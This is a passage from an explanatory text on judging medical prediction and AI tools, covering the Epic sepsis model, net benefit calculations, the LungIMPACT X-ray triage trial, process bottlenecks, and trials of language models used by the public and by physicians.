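The dementia software described earlier shows that the answer can depend on what accompanies the prediction. Jain and colleagues report the following results for the three groups of clinics in the software's trial.

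| | Usual care | Software alone | Software and patient questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients newly diagnosed with dementia | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Odds ratio compared with usual care (95% interval) | | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.11) | 1.31 (1.05 to 1.64) |

The software alone did not lead doctors to investigate more patients either. They carried out a diagnostic assessment for 27.8% of patients, compared with 29% under usual care. Diagnoses rose only at clinics that also asked patients to fill in a symptom questionnaire. The answers may have given doctors a more concrete reason to act than a flag based on old records.

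However, no group used the questionnaire without the software, so the trial cannot show whether the software contributed to the increase. A clinic might get the same result from the questionnaire alone. The number of diagnoses is also only a process measure.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Both checks would have raised doubts about Epic Systems' sepsis model, one of the most widely used prediction tools in medicine. Epic, whose health record software is in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. A reliable early warning would have been very valuable because early treatment of sepsis saves lives.

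The model's first weakness was what it was trained to predict. Epic trained it on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who helped to evaluate the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that it had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. But the main reason to want a warning is that clinicians miss some cases.

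In 2021, Singh and colleagues published an evaluation based on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the government's and excluded predictions the model made after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The results below are for an alert at a score of 6 or higher, which was within the range Epic recommended.

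| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and had a specificity of 83%. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%), and about seven of every eight alerts were false alarms (positive predictive value 12%).

Even a correct alert adds little if the patient is already on antibiotics. According to Healthcare Innovation, only 183 of the 843 septic patients with an alert had not received antibiotics in time, which meant before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to reach one of these 183 patients. The 183 are 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, but Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) describes them as 7% of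 the septic patients whom clinicians had missed. Clinicians treated many of the 2,552 on time, so the model must have found more than 7% of the patients they missed.

A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested the timing directly. It analysed 77,582 hospitalisations and scored the model three times, each time with a stricter limit on which predictions counted.

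| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues assumed that doctors suspected sepsis once they first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the septic patients, the first of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model did no better than guessing before that order. Its inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so much of its apparent skill probably came from detecting that a doctor was already worried. A model also has less information early in a hospital stay, which may explain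 part of the weaker performance before the order.

Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments and found that alerts arrived a median of 0 minutes before sepsis began. A comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. A model with poor accuracy may still help patients. According to MetroHealth, the earlier trial in which patients had more days alive and out of hospital with a sepsis flag used Epic's software.

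### Net benefit

Net benefit can be used to judge whether a tool with 843 correct alerts and 6,128 false alarms is better than no tool. It weighs false alarms against missed cases according to *p*, the lowest risk of sepsis at which a doctor would be willing to act.

Suppose *p* is 10%. Among ten patients with exactly this risk, one has sepsis and nine do not, and the doctor considers it just worthwhile to treat all ten. Nine unnecessary treatments then weigh as much as one necessary one, so each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a correct alert. In general, its weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives the formula

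net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where TP is the number of true positives (correct alerts), FP is the number of false positives (false alarms) and *n* is the total number of patients. For the Epic model at Michigan, the calculation is:

- At *p* = 10%, 843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 0.10/0.90 = 0.0219 − 0.0177 = **+0.0042**
- At *p* = 15%, 843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 0.15/0.85 = 0.0219 − 0.0281 = **−0.0062**

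A net benefit of 0.0042 is equivalent to finding about four septic patients per 1,000 hospitalisations without any false alarms. Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero. A doctor who would act at a 10% risk therefore gains slightly from the alerts, while one who would act only at 15% is better off ignoring them. The net benefit changes sign at a risk threshold of 12.1%, which is the tool's positive predictive value. This is true of any alert, because the positive predictive value is the average risk of the patients who trigger it.

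The tool also has to do better than the opposite policy of acting on every patient. With the Michigan figures, acting on everyone is better whenever *p* is below about 5.4%, the share of patients without an alert who had sepsis. So by this measure the model was useful only to someone who would act at a risk between about 5% and 12%. The right *p* depends on the action. Asking a nurse to look at the patient takes a few minutes, which justifies a low *p*. Strong antibiotics can have serious side effects and contribute to resistance, so a doctor may want a higher risk before giving them, unless the patient belongs to a group for whom waiting is very harmful.

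These calculations still count patients whom clinicians had treated on time anyway as gains. If we count only the other 183 correct alerts as gains, and the remaining 660 as neither gains nor losses, the net benefit at *p* = 10% falls from +0.0042 to −0.0129. It is then positive only for someone who would act at a risk below about 3%. This method understates the benefit if some of the 660 patients got their antibiotics on time because of an alert, and overstates it if repeated alerts about patients already on treatment distracted staff. The tool's true value as a guide to antibiotics probably lies between the two figures, so it may have been negative even at *p* = 10%.

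### The newer version

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adapt using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one. At the system with the lowest positive predictive value, alerts would now have a positive net benefit for a doctor who would act at a 10% risk, but still a negative one for a doctor who would act only at 15%.

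The new version also did much better on timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the health system. That leaves clinicians time to act, which the old version's warnings at Michigan did not.

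However, the test excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model needs a blood count to work reliably in that hour. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases at the four health systems. False alarms also remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

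Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version in silent mode at nine Massachusetts hospitals, so it scored live patients without showing anyone the results. They applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
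| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Based on SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The broadest definition gave more than twice as many cases as the strictest, in the same patients with the same scores. Net benefit also varied by definition and was lowest for the Adult Sepsis Event. A hospital therefore has to decide which patients it wants to find before it can say how well the model finds them.

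The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. A model can raise its AUROC by giving them low scores, but doctors learn little new from those scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate test order, but excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

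Neither study measured whether the new version reduces deaths, and the choice of target remains a problem. At the Massachusetts hospitals, the developers trained the model on Sepsis-3, whose usual computerised form counts patients as having a suspected infection only if a clinician ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help produce the label it predicted. The label's timing is also in doubt. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) asked 153 clinicians when they would treat patients in written cases, and their answers differed from the start of sepsis according to Sepsis-3. And if no clinician suspects sepsis in a patient who has it, the data record no sepsis. A model that correctly flagged this patient would be marked wrong, just as the depression model would have been if it had correctly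 flagged a cancer patient whose doctors had missed the signs.

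## Finding the step that limits the whole process

A tool can predict the right thing and lead clinicians to act sooner without shortening patients' wait for a diagnosis. This happens when the tool speeds up a step that was not causing the delay. The *limiting step* is the one whose speed or capacity determines the result of the whole process. If doctors request 60 CT scans a week and the hospital can do only 55, faster X-ray reports will not increase the number of scans done.

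### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT, the English trial of X-ray prioritisation, tested whether faster reports lead to faster diagnoses. Its organisers expected that they would, and predicted in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), that the software would change the timing of CT scans and therefore of diagnosis.

Five NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals, took part in the trial between July 2023 and December 2024. The analysis covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners. The qXR software analysed every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its markings. On randomly chosen days, it also sent a notification to the reading queue when it detected a possible abnormality, so that staff could report the X-ray immediately. On other days, the X-ray waited its normal turn.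 The trial therefore tested prioritisation and cannot show whether the software's markings made the reports more accurate.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if the report called for one | 7 days | 6 days |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
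| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis also did not differ significantly. Woznitza and colleagues give a 95% interval for time to diagnosis from 17% faster to 16% slower, or roughly a week in either direction. They had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten days, so it could have missed a smaller one.

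The typical CT scan came later than the typical diagnosis because the two figures describe different patients. The 53-day figure covers all 13,347 people who had a scan at any time after the X-ray, often for an unrelated reason, while the diagnosis figure covers only the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer. Among scans within 14 days of the X-ray, which were more likely to result from it, the median time to the scan was eight days in both groups.

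An interim result had looked more promising. Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reports figures that Woznitza presented at a radiology conference in 2024. Among 2,750 scans, the median time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 days without it, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared in the final analysis, which had almost five times as many scans, so it may have been due to chance. Even in the interim data, the 191 patients with cancer were not diagnosed faster. Their median time to diagnosis was 33.5 days with prioritisation and 30 days without it.

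### Why faster reports did not bring faster diagnoses

Prioritisation saved 13 hours, about 1% of 53 days. Even if all 13 hours had carried through, the median time to diagnosis would have fallen by only about half a day. Removing the wait for a report altogether would have saved about two days out of 46.

This calculation is approximate because the medians of separate steps do not add up to the median of the whole. If three patients wait 1, 1 and 10 days for a report and then 10, 1 and 1 days for a scan, the median wait is one day at each step, but their total waits are 11, 2 and 11 days, with a median of 11. Averages do add up (four days plus four days gives eight), but a few very long waits can dominate them. The safest method is to follow individual patients through all the steps.

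Woznitza, who led the trial, said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study. Under national guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. In the trial, only 477 patients had a scan within 72 hours, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without it. Across England in April 2025, the median wait was two days for the report on an X-ray requested by a general practitioner and 15 days for a chest CT scan.

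*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which staff at the five trusts had described the same problem. One radiologist compared same-day scanning to squeezing a balloon, because scanning some patients sooner would delay others. Another site had offered same-day CT scans before it had the software, and its staff expected little further gain. Patients pointed to delays that a tool for reading X-rays cannot shorten, because they occurred before the X-ray, when a general practitioner had dismissed their symptoms.

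However, the arithmetic would have given the wrong answer for an earlier trial. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, compared two ways of reporting X-rays, neither using AI, at one London hospital. Specially trained radiographers reported the X-ray before the patient left the department in half the sessions, and within 24 hours in the others. The median reporting times differed by only about an hour, but the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it.

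An hour mattered there because the patient was still in the building. If the X-ray looked suspicious, the radiographer requested a CT scan and the hospital offered it the same day, so the patient didn't have to wait for a separate appointment. Reports after 34 hours and after 47 hours both come too late for a same-day scan. The trial had only 49 patients with lung cancer, so the true gain could be much smaller than 31 days. Still, it shows that saving a little time can matter a great deal if it changes the next step.

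This result is also why Woznitza and his team say they could not have predicted LungIMPACT's outcome with certainty. They now propose that staff immediately check every X-ray the software flags and, if they confirm the abnormality, start further investigations. According to UCLH, the CT booking, clinical review and specialist referral should all begin before the patient leaves. LungIMPACT did not test this arrangement, which would need available scanner slots and staff as well as software.

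For some patients, the longest delay had a different cause. In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the software had flagged the X-ray but the person reporting it found nothing abnormal. The median time to diagnosis for these patients was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the person reporting a flagged X-ray also found an abnormality. Better reporting could have saved these patients far more than 13 hours, though perhaps not the whole difference, because some of the cancers may have been small and hard to confirm at the time.

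The British government is spending money on both reading and scanning. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million to put chest X-ray software in every English trust by 2029. As evidence, it cited an average reading time of four days, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. Reading time covers only the step the software performs, so these figures do not show that patients will start treatment sooner. LungIMPACT does not show that the investment is a mistake, because the software may help as a second reader. Five months later, the department's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) reported 125 more scanners, which add capacity at one of the steps where LungIMPACT's patients were waiting.

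### When reading is the limiting step

Prioritising an urgent scan can save time only when other scans are ahead of it in the queue to be read. If twelve scans are ahead and a radiologist needs ten minutes for each, moving the urgent one to the front gets it read two hours sooner.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference within a single US hospital. Software there moved CT scans up the queue if they seemed to show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The table gives the average time to a first report for patients who had a clot.

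| | Before the software | With the software | Saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 69 minutes | 47 minutes | 22 minutes (6 to 39) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 45 minutes | 42 minutes | 3 minutes (−11 to 17) |

The software was the same at all hours, but new examinations arrived more often in working hours, about every 2.2 minutes compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times. Thompson and colleagues put these intervals into a computer model along with the reading times, the number of radiologists, the share of patients with a clot and the software's accuracy. The model, which uses queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), predicted savings of 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes at other times, close to what they observed. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) also applies queueing theory to this problem.

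A hospital could make this calculation before buying such a tool, because its own records contain most of the numbers, though they need checking first. Thompson and colleagues had to discard about a third of the examinations because staff had entered scan times by hand and the report appeared to precede the scan. They also compared two periods rather than assigning the software at random, so something else may have changed between the periods. The model predicts only how soon the report is ready. Prioritisation adds no reading capacity, so faster reports for some patients can mean longer waits for others, as *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) found in simulations.

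### The chain from a flag to a benefit

Waiting is only one of the things that can come between a flag and a benefit. For a patient to benefit, the tool has to flag the case, clinicians must not already know about it, someone has to act on the flag, the action has to come in time, and the treatment has to work. If we estimate the share of cases that pass each link, counting only those that passed the links before it, we can multiply the shares to find how many patients benefit. With invented but plausible numbers:

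0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0216

So a tool that finds 90% of cases helps about 2.2% of patients with the condition. Raising its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99, a remarkable technical achievement, would increase that share only to 2.4%, or about two more patients in every 1,000. Persuading staff to act on 60% of the flags instead of 50% would do more, raising the share from 2.2% to 2.6%.

The next table shows how far the result could rise if one link became perfect and the others stayed the same.

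| Link | Share of cases that pass | Patients who would benefit if all passed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags the case | 0.9 | 2.4% |
| Clinicians do not already know | 0.3 | 7.2% |
| Someone acts on the flag | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| The action comes in time | 0.8 | 2.7% |
| The treatment works | 0.2 | 10.8% |

The weakest links offer the most room for improvement, though a hospital cannot always change them. It cannot make a drug work better, but it might choose a tool aimed at cases its doctors tend to miss. The Michigan data on the Epic Sepsis Model show that this second link can matter a lot. Most of the septic patients the model flagged received antibiotics in time, so only about 7% of all septic patients were both flagged and not treated in time.

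Changing one link can also affect another. If a developer raises sensitivity by lowering the threshold, staff may take each flag less seriously because more are false alarms. If sensitivity rose to 0.99 while the share of flags that staff acted on fell from 0.5 to 0.4, only 1.9% of patients would benefit, fewer than before. The calculation leaves out any harm from the false alarms, which a hospital would have to subtract.

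### When a more sensitive tool finds fewer cases

A more sensitive tool can find fewer cases even if staff never lose trust in it. Suppose ten patients on a hospital's wards have a condition and staff have time to review 50 flags.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition whom it flags | 10 | 8 |
| Other patients whom it flags | 190 | 42 |
| Total flags | 200 | 50 |
| Cases found in 50 reviews | 2.5 on average | 8 |

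Tool A flags every case, but staff can review only a quarter of its flags. If they choose flags at random, they find a quarter of the cases on average. Tool B misses two patients, but staff using it find more than three times as many cases as they do with Tool A.

The usual net benefit calculation can rank the wrong tool first here because it counts every flag as if staff dealt with it. Suppose reviews are quick enough that staff would do 100 to find one case. Each false alarm then weighs 1/99 as much as a correct flag. Tool A's net benefit is 10 − 190/99 = 8.1 cases and tool B's is 8 − 42/99 = 7.6, so A seems slightly better. If we count only the 50 flags that staff can review, A's net benefit falls to 2.5 − 47.5/99 = 2.0, while B's stays at 7.6. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit under such a limit the realised net benefit.

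Hospitals in Greater Manchester had to make a similar choice when they configured software to prioritise chest X-rays. The software could look for 124 findings, and each hospital had to decide which of them should make an X-ray urgent. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* compares several options. With 18 findings treated as urgent, the software flagged 10.8% of X-rays and caught 90.8% of visible lung cancers. With 41, it caught 97.3% but flagged 37.9%.

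If 1% of patients had a visible cancer, as the study assumed, 100 urgent readings would find about eight cancers with the shorter list but fewer than three with the longer one. The longer list would be better if radiologists had time to read every flagged X-ray urgently. The hospitals chose a list of 32 findings, which caught 95.9% of the cancers and flagged 21.6% of X-rays.

If tool A gives each patient a score, staff can review the 50 patients with the highest scores instead of picking flags at random. That would justify using tool A if at least nine of the ten cases were among those 50. Its perfect sensitivity does not guarantee this, and neither does a high AUROC, which averages over the whole ranking, not just the top. Staff also need access to the scores. The Manchester software's triage function records only whether each finding is present, so it doesn't give them a ranking.

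Staff can review the 50 highest scores only if they have all the scores. When patients arrive throughout the day and cannot wait until evening, the hospital has to set a threshold in advance that will produce about 50 flags.

In *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026) tried this in Glasgow with qXR, the software from LungIMPACT. They combined its separate scores for findings such as nodules and cavities into one score and set the threshold to flag 15% of X-rays, the share that local radiologists could handle. The table shows the results on 979 test X-rays, 77 of which an expert panel considered urgently suspicious for cancer.

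| Method | X-rays flagged | Suspicious X-rays found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds recommended by the company | 11.1% | 33 of 77 |
| Combined score, threshold set for capacity | 12.5% | 46 of 77 |
| Combined score, threshold set for accuracy alone | 23.8% | 64 of 77 |

Ranking by the combined score found many more suspicious X-rays for almost the same number of flags, which supports the reply. But staying within the capacity limit still meant missing 18 that a lower threshold would have caught. The threshold also did not keep the workload at 15% everywhere. It flagged 25.8% of an older set of X-rays that included hospital inpatients, so a hospital would have to reset it whenever its mix of patients changed. The panel judged only images, so the study does not show how many of these patients had cancer.

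Staff also need to get a score while they can still use it. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) used records of 19,331 surgical admissions to simulate a clinician who tries to prevent readmissions. One risk score had an AUROC of 0.737 but was available only on the day of discharge, while another model, with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.728, gave its prediction soon after surgery.

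| Clinician's schedule | Future readmissions among patients seen: score at discharge | Prediction after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Eight patients every Monday | 91 | 155 |
| Eight patients every weekday | 456 | 502 |

With the later score, a clinician who worked only on Mondays could choose only among patients leaving that day, while the earlier prediction let the clinician choose among everyone recovering on the wards. The difference shrank when the clinician worked every weekday, because fewer patients left without a chance of being seen. The figures count readmissions the clinician had a chance to prevent, and the simulation could not show how many a visit would prevent.

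### How to map the process before buying a tool

To look for the limiting step, a hospital can list every step in the care of the patients the tool is meant to help, from their first symptom to the end of treatment. For each step, it should record how long patients wait, how long the work takes, how many requests arrive and how many requests staff can complete. A long wait does not always mean a shortage of capacity, because a laboratory culture that needs three days to grow will take that long however few samples there are.

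Here is an invented example for the woman with the cough.

| Step | Average wait | Requests per week | Capacity per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray report | 2 days | 400 | 450 |
| CT scan | 15 days | 60 | 55 |
| Specialist clinic | 7 days | 25 | 30 |
| Tests to confirm the diagnosis | 12 days | 15 | 18 |

The waits add up to 36 days, and the wait for the report makes up two of them. The CT scanner is the limiting step, and its queue grows by five patients a week. Software that halved the wait for a report would put patients into that queue a day earlier, and would lengthen the queue if it led to more scan requests.

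Suppose the hospital adds ten scans a week instead. A 15-day wait at 55 scans a week means about 118 people are in the queue. With 65 scans and 60 requests a week, the queue would shrink by five people a week and take about 24 weeks to clear. During that time, the clinic would receive about 30 patients a week and the testing service about 18, which is all they can handle. Adding still more scans would move the queue to them, so the hospital should repeat the measurements after each change.

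Weekly averages can hide a queue that forms only at certain times, as the US hospital's working hours show. A hospital is therefore better off taking times from individual patients' records and looking at busy and quiet periods separately. It can then subtract the tool's likely time saving from each patient's record and recalculate when that patient would have been diagnosed. If an earlier report would only have meant a longer wait for the same scan slot, the tool would have saved that patient no time.

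Records show only what happened under the old arrangements. In the London trial of immediate reporting, subtracting an hour from each patient's wait would have predicted almost no benefit. The hospital should therefore also ask the people who run the next step what they would do differently if the result reached them sooner. A faster report is useful if a booking clerk could then offer a scan that afternoon, but if the first free slot is in two weeks either way, the money would probably do more good if spent on scanning capacity.

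## What happens when clinicians and patients use the output

A correct output leads to a correct decision only if someone notices it, understands it and trusts it enough to act. For example, a free scan slot doesn't help if staff ignore the report that should prompt a scan. Chatbot users also affect the output itself, because the answer depends on what they type.

### A trial of chatbots with the public

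In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a health service on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

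The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's result for conditions in the table comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

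| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Participants without a model | 47% | about 43% |

Participants given a model were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing a service. The choice of service matters more for health, since it determines whether someone with a dangerous headache goes to hospital. The models alone were not very good at choosing a service either.

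When participants described the case in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers, so about half of those who received a correct suggestion did not use it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. In participants' final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, which is only slightly more, so participants apparently could not tell which suggestions to keep.

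Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail, and one recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

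Similar messages could get very different answers. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but the symptoms both described can also mean meningitis, so both needed urgent care.

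The participants were not ill, which limits what the trial can show about real patients. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without checking a scenario, but may be too frightened to describe it clearly.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues tried two ways to find such problems without recruiting more than a thousand people. One used 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

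In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario and instructions to act like someone without medical knowledge, then consulted one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real participants did. They also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard, because their scores were unrelated to real participants' scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a service.

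One likely reason is that telling a model to act as if it had no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge. GPT-4o may still have reported the symptoms that mattered and recognised the correct suggestion in the reply. The simulated patients were also too similar to each other. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did.

### Trials with doctors

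Even doctors, who know which symptoms matter, scored only slightly higher with a model's help. In the trial described earlier, from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same written cases.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, kept to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers made the comparison. They had refined the prompt they used for the model alone, and the scoring gave points for writing out the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A physician with an hour for up to six cases may not do this as thoroughly as a model does.

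Later trials found gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians paste each case into a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its assessment with theirs and point out disagreements. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82% after seeing the model's. The score without the model, 75%, comes from the second group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

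The model alone scored no higher than in the earlier trial, so a stronger model is unlikely to explain the better results. A more plausible explanation is that the model took much less work to use, because Everett and colleagues did not require physicians to write their own prompt or decide which details to include. Different physicians and graders took part in the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

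*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, also by Goh and colleagues, tested 92 physicians on decisions about patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). That paper also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors with a language model did better on average at several diagnostic tasks, though the results varied and many may be biased. Like Goh's first trial, the two later ones used written cases rather than real patients.

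### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

An average gain can hide two opposite errors. Some doctors reject correct advice, and others show automation bias, accepting wrong advice because it comes from a machine. The invented example below shows how the two errors combine over 100 cases.

- A doctor working alone gets 70 cases right and 30 wrong.
- The model is right in 20 of the 30 cases the doctor gets wrong. If the doctor accepts its advice in 65% of them, that adds 13 correct answers.
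- The model is wrong in 5 of the 70 cases the doctor gets right. If the doctor accepts its advice in 40% of them, that removes 2 correct answers.

The doctor ends up with 81 correct answers. Accepting all the good advice would add seven, and rejecting all the bad advice would add two.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both errors in 46 physicians. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the correct answer only 64% of the time. Their reactions also depended on whether the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer.

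| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians tended to trust both good and bad advice more when it came with a citation. This does not prove that the citations caused the trust, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to think that the source supports it.

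In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses with AI help, depending on the doctor. Some also changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but all the senior doctors made more corrections than new errors.

Explanations may not be enough to protect users from bad advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A physician's answer can also influence the AI's, and a second opinion is less useful if it partly repeats the first. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but judging from the transcripts, it did not always do so.

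### Certified software that saved time

ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial by Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model tool certified in Europe for medical use. The trial randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with the tool or with their usual resources. The results below come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), except for physicians' accuracy before they used any help, which comes from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

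| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The software alone was right in only 33.3% of cases, the same share as the physicians who used it, so they had not failed to benefit from an accurate tool. Still, their average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57%, and the researchers saw signs of substantial over-reliance. The cases were difficult, drawn from published reports, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, so accuracy could be much higher in ordinary practice.

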